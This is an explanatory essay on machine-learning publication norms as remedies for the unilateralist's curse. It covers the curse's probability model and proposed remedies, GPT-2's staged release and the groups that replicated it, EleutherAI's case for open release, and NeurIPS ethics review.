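# Collective Publication Norms in Machine Learning as Remedies for Unilateral Release

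## The unilateralist's curse and what would remedy it

Collective publication norms in machine learning are shared rules or procedures for deciding whether, when and in what form a research group releases its work. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their abilities from data instead of hand-written rules. "Release" means making a model, its weights, its code or a finding available outside the group that made it. Weights are the numerical parameters that hold what a trained model has learned, and a model has open weights if anyone may download them.

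That group usually decides alone. Since 2019, parts of the field have tried to bring other people into the decision, or at least to slow it down. Developers have published weaker versions of a model before stronger ones. A leading conference has required authors to write about the social effects of their work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, has issued guidance. Researchers have proposed a review board, and competing companies have set up channels to tell one another about risks and flaws.

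One argument for such norms comes from philosophy and is older than any of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas first set it out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The final version, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), appeared in *Social Epistemology*. None of its examples concerns AI. In one, scientists working on a vaccine have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publication would help people who want to build defences against such a virus, but also people who want a weapon. Most of the group think it too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become common knowledge. The dissenter means well, but the result goes against the judgement of nearly everyone who considered the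 matter.

### The model

In a unilateralist situation, any one of several actors can bring about an outcome for everyone, whatever the others think. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that all the actors care only about the common good, and that the outcome is worth the same whoever brings it about. Its true value, V\*, may be positive or negative, and nobody knows it. Each of the N actors forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error d, which is independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

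Suppose V\* is negative, so that nobody should act. An actor goes wrong when its error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means when d exceeds −V\*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. Then each actor errs with probability

p = 1 − F(−V\*).

The harmful act stays undone only if all N actors avoid the mistake. Because the errors are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

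P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

If V\* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a single actor acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. The risk grows even though no individual becomes more careless, because only one actor needs to overestimate.

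The unilateralist's curse is this tendency for harmful actions to happen too often because the actor with the most favourable estimate decides. The name adapts the "winner's curse" of auction theory, in which the winning bidder has usually overestimated the object's worth. The curse is also related to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a group's average judgement tends to improve as the group grows, provided that its members are right more often than not and err independently. But the outcome of a unilateralist situation depends on the group's most favourable judgement, which gets worse as the group grows.

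The actors are much more likely to carry out a harmful act than to leave an equally beneficial one undone. If V\* = +1, the good act goes undone only if all five actors are too pessimistic, and the odds of that are about one in ten thousand. The risk also depends on how harmful the act is. At V\* = −3, the chance that any of the five goes ahead is under 1%, because few errors are that large. The curse does most of its damage when an act is harmful but not obviously so, and well-informed people could reasonably disagree about it.

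Changing who decides greatly changes these numbers, even if nobody's judgement improves. The table gives the error rates for five actors under several decision rules, assuming the same normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead (V\* = −1) | Good act goes undone (V\* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| One designated actor decides for all | 16% | 16% |
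| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All follow the average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |

The veto row shows the curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues count it as the same problem, and their examples include the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, any one of which can block a resolution. A review board whose members could each stop a publication would therefore replace a bias toward publishing with a bias against it. Letting a single designated actor decide removes the group's bias, but that actor is as fallible as any one person, so many mistakes can remain.

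### The principle of conformity and three ways to follow it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Well-meaning actors in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, to the point where, if all of them did the same, the group would act neither too often nor too rarely. The principle doesn't specify how to achieve this, but they describe three ways.

The first remedy is collective deliberation, in which the actors share their data and reasoning in the hope that their estimates converge. The 2013 version calls fully shared information ideal where it is achievable, and the bottom row of the table supports this. It often isn't achievable, because communication takes time and the actors may not know who the others are. When the dispute is over whether to disclose dangerous knowledge, briefing everyone may itself amount to disclosure.

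Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree about a project's net value after sharing all the facts and arguing them through. Pooling information works so well in their model because the actors differ only by random error, which averaging cancels. Averaging does not remove the disagreement between two laboratories that put different weights on open research and the danger of misuse. If each can still act alone, the one more in favour of release still decides, though with better information. A channel for exchanging information is therefore different from a joint decision procedure, which is a vote, board or other agreed process whose result settles whether a release goes ahead.

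The second remedy needs no communication. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than their estimate of the object's value, because winning suggests that they overestimated it. An actor in a unilateralist situation can reason in the same way. Its choice matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, so it should assume that they have and work out the likely value of V\* in that case. It should therefore require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which V\* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with the same variance. A lone actor should then act on any estimate above zero. With two actors the best threshold for each is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

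With four actors and V\* = −1, raising the threshold for acting from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a wrongful act from 50% to about 9%. At V\* = +1, somebody still acts 94% of the time with the higher threshold. But each actor needs some idea of how many others there are and how reliable everyone's estimates are, and has to count on the rest to use the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could usually do the calculation, or that real values can be quantified in a way that suits it.

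*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about this remedy but also shows its limits. Suppose five researchers each form an impression of whether a paper would do good, these impressions are right three times in four, and good and bad papers are equally common. A researcher with a favourable impression, who expects the others to publish if theirs are favourable too, should reason that her choice matters only if the other four impressions are unfavourable. In that case the paper has a 1 in 28 chance of being good, and she should not publish. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody publishes whatever their impression, so she can infer nothing from the others' silence and has only her own impression to go on. The solution is for each researcher to publish on a favourable impression only some of the time. With fifteen such researchers,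 the essay puts the right frequency at about 15%. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper then falls from 99%, when everyone follows their first impression, to about 43%. A majority vote would bring it below 2%, so careful reasoning on one's own helps, but much less than asking the others.

Under moral deference, the third remedy, an actor may remain convinced that release would be good but still follows the group's judgement against it. The paper summarises this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Many different rules would produce this deference. Bostrom and colleagues note that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse if everyone obeyed it, but nobody would obey such a rule. They offer three more plausible norms.

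Under one of these norms, an actor defers to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, when everyone doing so would lift the curse. One example is the screening that some biology journals adopted for papers that could be misused. This norm has the advantage of requiring no new institutions. But where no international rule exists, the country most optimistic about an initiative will permit it, and the unilateralist situation recurs among states.

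Under a different norm, those able to act hold an actual majority vote, then follow the result and urge others to follow it. One wildly optimistic estimate cannot swing the vote, because the outcome depends on the median. Agreement by consensus can also keep one optimist from deciding for everyone. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

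Where a real vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it thinks a majority of those able to act would be in favour. This works only as well as the actor's guess about the others' views, and people tend to overestimate how many agree with them. It should still restrain those who know they are unusually optimistic.

Both kinds of vote require deciding who gets to vote. The people able to act are easy to identify, but they may not be a fair sample. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people cannot carry out an initiative because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means, so a vote among those who can leans towards people who expected good to come of it. The vote could instead include everyone the decision affects, but if it concerns dangerous knowledge, outsiders cannot judge what they have not seen, and showing it to them is itself a release. The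 2013 working paper suggests that insiders could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. It is also disputed whether more deference would have left the world better off, since much progress began with people who defied their peers.

### How well the release of AI models fits

Open weights fit the argument closely in one respect, because a single release is enough and nobody can undo it. A published finding is much the same, since readers cannot unlearn it. Hosting platforms can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts that as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two open-weight models, acknowledges that after release attackers could retrain the models for harm and OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke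 access. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, adds only that halting downloads can slow the spread.

The owner of a closed model can open it at any time, but nobody can close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. A laboratory that withholds a model this year will therefore face the same choice next year, perhaps under new management or with less money, and must decide against release every time to keep the model closed. Tse and colleagues also expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model, and the curse depends on such differences in judgement.

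In other respects, the unilateralist's curse describes model release only loosely. Only OpenAI can choose to release OpenAI's weights, so the outcome that any of several actors can bring about has to be defined more generally, as a model with a certain level of ability becoming available to everyone. This definition works when several groups have models of similar strength or could each reproduce the same finding. It works less well for a developer far ahead of the rest, whose choice is closer to that of a lone actor.

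Developers' motives are a bigger departure from the model, in which everyone wants the common good and harm comes only from error. A company may release weights because doing so is good business, whatever it believes about the public interest. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, shows that the distortion can go either way. A developer that relies on revenue from paid access may withhold more than society would want. One that gains from wide adoption, or from making a competitor's product cheap, may release too much, because the harm from misuse falls on third parties. Self-interest also affects arguments about release; Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls the debate over open models extremely opportunistic. Warning a self-interested developer about overestimation does not address its motives, since its estimate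 of the common good may already be accurate. To defer, it would have to give up revenue, and the 2016 paper offers no reason for it to do so.

Some writers now use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations the original model excludes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, each of which believes that it alone would be a safe steward. In this race, the value of the outcome depends on who finishes first, whereas in the original model it makes no difference who acts. A vote on whether to proceed would not settle the companies' dispute over who should lead.

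Errors are probably not independent either. Developers read the same papers and run many of the same tests, so they may miss the same danger. Tse and colleagues report that the usual methods for evaluating a model's safeguards can make them look more durable than they are, which may be one such shared error. Correlation weakens the curse: if five actors always make the same errors, the chance that at least one of them errs falls from 58% to 16%, the same as for a single actor. But it also makes voting less useful, since a majority vote among those five errs 16% of the time instead of 3%. The 2013 working paper notes that majority voting can survive a certain amount of correlation, but consulting people who think alike will help less than the table suggests.

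AI models are partial substitutes for one another, so each release alters the value of the next, whereas in the model of the unilateralist's curse one act settles the matter for good. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and compared it with models already available. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that it might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier, a finding that contributed to OpenAI's decision to release. This comparison measures what specialists call "marginal risk", and the reasoning is sound for any single case. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound over successive releases into a large one. The most optimistic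 developer therefore influences later decisions as well, because its release becomes the baseline against which everyone else measures the next.

Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people with no other route to a comparable ability. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, so restriction delays the defenders longer. These figures are assumed, not measured, and opportunistic attackers with no substitute could still make restriction the better choice. But the example shows that V\* for a given model depends on what substitutes are available, and that two careful actors could disagree even about its sign.

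### Four questions for any publication norm

The model and its remedies suggest what a norm would have to do to counter the curse, and four questions test whether a given norm did so.

Consultation counts only if the actor asked someone else whether to release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI showed its testing methods to outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) stated that it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. That kind of review can correct an actor's estimate, but it leaves the decision with the actor.

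Deference to a group can be observed only when an actor's own judgement differs from the group's, as when an actor who favours release withholds because the group opposes it. A laboratory that withholds a model because of its own worries has followed its own estimate, as every actor does in the unilateralist's curse before any remedy is applied. This caution may be wise, but it is not evidence that a norm has changed anything.

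A norm that covers only some of the actors who could release still reduces the risk of wrongful release, but even one holdout raises that risk substantially compared with full compliance. If four of five actors abide by a majority vote and the fifth follows its own estimate, the chance of a wrongful release at V\* = −1 is about 17%, against 58% when all five follow their own estimates and 3% when all five comply. Nearly all of that 17% comes from the holdout. The holdout is likely to be the actor most in favour of release, since that actor has the most to lose by submitting to a vote.

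A review must happen before the weights or the finding become public to affect that release, because publication is irreversible. A later review can influence only future decisions. If a company instead provides access through its own servers, it can end that access at any time, so a late objection may still be useful.

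## GPT-2: staged release and the groups that replicated it, 2019

The debate on publication norms in machine learning began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 and declined to publish in full. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write new text. GPT-2 learned from about 8 million web pages, and its largest version had roughly 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time, but a good result often took a few tries, and the text sometimes contained factual errors such as fires burning under water.

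OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, without the training data or training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding the larger versions would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

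OpenAI took this decision alone, but with other developers in mind. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, traces the decision to the months when staff were trying out the model internally. Some people urged the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting applications. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the team expected Google to publish in the ordinary way and wanted to shape the discussion first.

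In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted "staged release" in May, a plan to publish successively larger versions with time in between to study their effects. The table lists OpenAI's releases alongside those of other groups with similar models.

| Date in 2019 | Group | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters |
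| May | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, and sample texts from all four sizes |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Smaller Grover models and training code; the largest model on request |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters |
| 22 August | Students at Brown University | OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters |
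| September | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | The largest Grover model, to everyone |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 1,558 million parameters |

Early accounts give the two smallest versions of GPT-2 as 117 and 345 million parameters, because OpenAI had miscounted and later corrected the figures.

### What OpenAI learned while it waited

During the delay, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the generated text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text. Each partnership took a long time to negotiate, and OpenAI published a template of the legal agreement so others could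 copy it.

OpenAI published its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), in August and updated it in November. The company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. By November some people were still discussing spam and phishing, but there was no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it.

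The absence of misuse is weak evidence that the full model was safe, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the period. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminal groups, the actors with the most resources, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The partners' experiments were less reassuring. The Middlebury team retrained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda. At Cornell, people rated the credibility of generated news at 6.91 out of 10 for the largest model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the narrow gap between the top two as a reason to publish the largest, measuring the added risk against its own previous release. It had also built a detector that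 recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but considered that rate too low for the detector to be used without other checks.

In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, had decided not to release some of its models, and the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a version the size of the public GPT-2. But some developers may have had commercial reasons never to publish, in which case they were not deferring to anyone.

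The conversations were awkward because they required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems, and OpenAI often did not know whom to approach. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in the final report that they had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or when other laboratories would publish something similar. The report therefore recommended communication channels between organisations, because the effect of one group's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. It also called for better ways to weigh harms against benefits, and for legal and technical arrangements that would let outsiders study a model before its release.

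### Grover: a delay by people who saw little danger

In late May 2019 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that specialised in generating fake news stories. The project had taken about two months. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team published the smaller models, the training code and a detector built from the same system, but gave the largest model only to researchers who asked for it.

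Rowan Zellers, the lead researcher, explained the reasoning in *Why We Released Grover* (2019), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Zellers thought the danger was limited because the detector could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy, and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message. Training the largest model had cost $35,000, so a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger one. Anyone building defences also needed to test them against the strongest available generator. More than 30 research teams had received Grover.

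Zellers criticized OpenAI for keeping its larger models from researchers, and Shevlane had the impression after an interview that Zellers would happily have published the largest Grover model at once. The team waited because other specialists in language processing considered such models dangerous, and immediate publication might "rub people the wrong way". The team showed modest deference to its peers by acting more cautiously than its own assessment of the risk required.

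The team's precautions were incomplete. Zellers vetted applicants by searching for their names online, and the published code included training code, which OpenAI had withheld. In September the team released the largest model to everyone, saying that other large language models had become public in the meantime.

Zellers was not satisfied with this way of deciding either. The team had made its rules "in a completely unilateral way", according to the essay in The Gradient, and another group with a larger model might choose different ones. Zellers suggested that researchers could upload a potentially dangerous model to a paper repository, where community members would study the code of a smaller version and reviewers would vote on whether to publish the full weights. The decision would have been joint, unlike in OpenAI's partnerships, where the partners supplied evidence and OpenAI decided.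 Zellers offered the proposal only as a sketch with unresolved problems.

### Connor Leahy's decision to withhold

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replication of the largest GPT-2 model. In the technical post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that the work took around 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. The cost was low because a Google programme for researchers had provided the main computing power free. Leahy had never used this type of model before the project, and promised to publish the replication on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

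Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made replicating GPT-2 more attractive to him. He told Shevlane that putting something off limits makes it more enticing. A norm of withholding can therefore encourage the replication it is meant to delay, at least among people who enjoy a challenge.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the post, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than the company had in public, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as one example. The call left Leahy somewhat more worried about the model but still inclined to release it.

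Leahy changed the decision after a second conversation, with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that works on the safety of very advanced AI. Shlegeris agreed that publication would do little direct harm, but argued that the precedent mattered. OpenAI was trying to establish that a laboratory could take its time over a release, Shlegeris said, and the field would need that norm when systems became much more powerful. Leahy was persuaded at once, and did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm. On 13 June, a week after the original announcement, Leahy declared that the model would stay private.

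By then the decision had little practical effect, because the model was poor. With OpenAI's help, Leahy had measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Leahy's *Addendum* gives 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 on one standard test, and 109.47 against 8.63 on another. Leahy doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. The remaining reasons to withhold it were that somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and that publishing it would undermine the message about norms.

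Leahy's choice is the clearest candidate for real deference in the episode, because Leahy had announced a release and called it off after talking to others. But it fits the definition imperfectly, because Leahy's own judgement had changed by the time of the decision. It is also unclear which group Leahy would have been deferring to. Leahy thought that most of the people who responded to the announcement favoured publication, so a vote among them would have supported release. Leahy was persuaded by a single good argument, which makes the case closer to collective deliberation. The Grover team's delay, though partial and short, is a better example of acting on other people's worries without sharing them.

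Leahy's decision still involved some moral deference. Leahy remained doubtful that this particular model was dangerous, and Shlegeris did not press the point. Leahy complied with a norm when it seemed unnecessary so that it might hold when it was needed. People who expect to face many such decisions have a reason to do the same, even when they are confident about the current one.

The circumstances were unusually favourable for persuading Leahy to withhold his GPT-2 replica. He had publicly announced a release date and asked for objections, which gave Shlegeris time to argue against release. OpenAI replied quickly and respectfully. Leahy already admired Shlegeris's institute, and had no investors or employer waiting for the release. Nothing obliged the next student to give notice, or ensured that someone persuasive would get in touch.

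### OpenGPT-2, CTRL and the end of the delay

The next students to replicate GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their 1.5-billion-parameter model, putting it online on 22 August 2019. Both were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. OpenAI had reported that same month that coordination was possible. According to Shevlane, this was the first time anyone could easily download a model roughly equal to the largest GPT-2. On most tests the replication scored slightly worse than the original but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

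Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that their own success showed it was not. They reasoned that if two newcomers could replicate it, many others could too. They also adopted Zellers's argument that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so publication would help defenders. Google's research programme again provided the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000.

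The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Many people could replicate the model, but that did not mean they had done so or would publish it, and several groups with the ability were holding back. The release on 22 August helped anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 but lacked the skill or the $50,000 to replicate it. The case for release therefore rests mainly on the benefit to defenders.

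The students also did not discuss the release with those most concerned about it. Gokaslan and colleagues report several unsuccessful attempts to reach the creators of GPT-2, but these were requests for technical details. Shevlane notes that the students did not contact OpenAI's policy team about their plan to publish. A reply to their emails might have led to the kind of conversation that Leahy had.

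The Brown students who built OpenGPT-2 also relied heavily on the Grover team's training code, which they adapted while leaving most of its settings unchanged. The Grover team had tried to be careful by withholding its largest model, but it released what others needed to train another, and it published its own after other large models appeared. At each point, the most permissive decision made the next release easier to carry out and to justify.

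In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that gave users more control over the content and style of its text. They could, for example, have it imitate an online forum about conspiracy theories. Salesforce's researchers argued that publication would let others check their results and study defences, and that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums were not an adequate way to govern misuse. They attached a list of uses to avoid, which had no legal force. They had discussed the release with staff at the Partnership on AI, but not with OpenAI's policy team.

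Shevlane counts Salesforce's release of its model as a defection from staged release, while Solaiman and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, cite it as an example of an organisation testing the Partnership on AI's early work on responsible publication. Both descriptions are fair, because Salesforce consulted an outside body and wrote carefully about the ethics, but it published its model two months before OpenAI released its own.

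When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, it cited the low rate of misuse and the experience of its partners. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision. Shevlane's thesis calls staged release a "partial success" because it was about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model comparable to the largest version.

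Other developers continued to use staged release, which proved vulnerable to leaks by people who held a copy of the model, as well as to replication by rivals. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned in 2022 to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

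### Exaggerated danger or practice for stronger models?

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and MIT Technology Review reported that some dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt. One critic joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had improved the record on a standard test by 0.8 points, though on another test in the same announcement, the best perplexity had improved from 99 to 8.6. Still, the methods were familiar, and many in the field saw GPT-2 as an ordinary step forward. Shevlane observes that a laboratory that calls its own model a new kind of risk will almost always seem to be claiming credit for a breakthrough, which university researchers were quick to resent.

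Others took the worry seriously but disagreed with the remedy. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted the next day on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued for release but did not claim to know the right answer. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that suppressing access is appropriate only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that doing so with GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. A reply in the same publication, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

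OpenAI staff told Shevlane that the staged release was partly symbolic, a defence that did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. They expected rapid progress and wanted to begin changing publication norms "when it will seem like a big joke" so that the field would be ready when it mattered. In November OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule, even though others had already released larger models, to give the community a complete test case.

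Practising on a weak model makes sense because mistakes do little harm. But people who have heard one warning that came to nothing may be slower to believe the next. Looking back on the decision in 2024, Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison (2024), who quotes him in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by then training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20.

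### EleutherAI's case for open release

In July 2020, a year after withholding a model for the sake of a norm, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as an online chat group for people who wanted to openly replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed and provided access to it through its own servers. EleutherAI, which Leahy helped lead, was the best-known effort to publish what OpenAI had kept closed. Its volunteers released the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021.

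EleutherAI defended this in a blog essay that InfoQ (2021), a news site for software developers, attributes to Leahy. It argued that important safety research requires direct access to large models, because researchers need to examine their internal workings and some abilities appear only at scale. It also argued that GPT-3 had been used without catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to study, and that it was better to learn from them before more dangerous ones arrived.

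EleutherAI next argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had occurred when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded organisations in several countries were already building their own. Finally, EleutherAI maintained that delaying language models would not protect public debate from manipulation, because people could manipulate it by cheaper means, and that society would have to study the attacks and develop defences.

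The second argument depends on who does the harm. EleutherAI supposed that the most dangerous 1% of actors cause over 99% of the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. Solaiman and colleagues had similarly concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or middling skills and resources. The two sides largely agreed about whom a delay would stop, but not about whether stopping them was worth much. EleutherAI gave no data for the 99% figure, and its argument is much weaker if ordinary fraudsters and harassers cause a substantial share of the harm.

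The essay did say that EleutherAI would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. This preserves part of the reasoning behind Leahy's decision in 2019, which was always about future systems. But EleutherAI set the threshold itself, and its members had become "quite certain" of the benefits through internal discussion. A group that forms to replicate a model is likely to be more optimistic about publishing it than the field as a whole.

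### The four questions applied to GPT-2

Consultation was common in 2019. OpenAI worked with partners, Leahy invited objections from anyone, and Salesforce spoke to the Partnership on AI, although the Brown students asked OpenAI only for technical help. Deference was rarer, and the best evidence for it is the Grover team's delay and, with the reservations above, Leahy's change of mind. The main weakness was coverage, because staged release bound only OpenAI, and two students were able to release a comparable model to the public. Staged release did better on timing, because each stage let OpenAI and its partners study a smaller model before a larger one became public. However, nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the next stage.

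## NeurIPS: impact statements and ethics review, 2020 to 2026

Staged release left the decision with each developer. At academic conferences, other researchers decide which papers to accept, and authors care a great deal about the result. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began using this influence to make authors think about the harm their work might do.

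NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements and ethics review at the same time. Authors had to describe the possible good and bad social effects of their work in the statement, but an author who foresaw harm could describe it and publish anyway. In ethics review, specialists examine papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged. This comes closer to a joint decision procedure because it gives a panel some say over acceptance, but authors can still release their work without the conference.

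### How the 2020 rules worked

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), trace the idea of impact statements to a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who wanted peer review to consider a paper's negative consequences as well as its benefits. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) made a statement discussing both compulsory, but did not count it towards the eight-page limit. In answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) allowed people with very theoretical work to write that the section did not apply, and gave others unfinished sentences to complete.

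Researchers disagreed about the requirement from the start. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quotes Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto, who expected the requirement to trivialise important issues. Joe Redmon, co-creator of a well-known object detection system, had already given up research in that field because of its possible dangers. He thought almost no facial recognition work would get published if people took its social impact seriously.

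Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), each reviewer answered separate questions about whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact and whether the research itself raised ethical concerns. Such concerns included methods or data that reinforced unfair bias, and work whose main purpose was harm or injury. Reviewers had to keep their overall score independent of the ethical concern. If the area chair, a senior researcher overseeing a batch of papers, shared the concern, the paper could go to the ethics specialists.

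The program chairs, who run the whole selection, had recruited an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers. They saw only papers that had also received strong technical reviews, which left 13 of the more than 9,400 submissions. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog, quotes the chairs' report. The conference rejected four of the 13 "because of ethical considerations", accepted seven on conditions, and apparently accepted the other two unconditionally. Some authors had to discuss the risks more clearly in their impact statement, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

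Reserving ethics review for strong papers saved effort, since the conference was going to reject the others anyway. But it meant that a technically weak paper with a dangerous finding got no ethical assessment, and its authors could publish it elsewhere without hearing a specialist's objection.

The conference had not published its criteria either. The Computational Complexity post warned of a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because someone dislikes their research questions. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) confirm in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that no public guidelines existed in the first year. They wrote some for the second, after critics including the Partnership on AI had asked for more structure.

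### Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020?

Published accounts conflict on whether NeurIPS could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. Liu and colleagues write that it could not, and that it gained that power in 2021. The answers to authors' questions seem to support this account, because they rule out rejection based solely on the broader impact section. But the call for papers expressly allowed rejection for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Michael Littman, the communications chair, also told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers before final acceptance.

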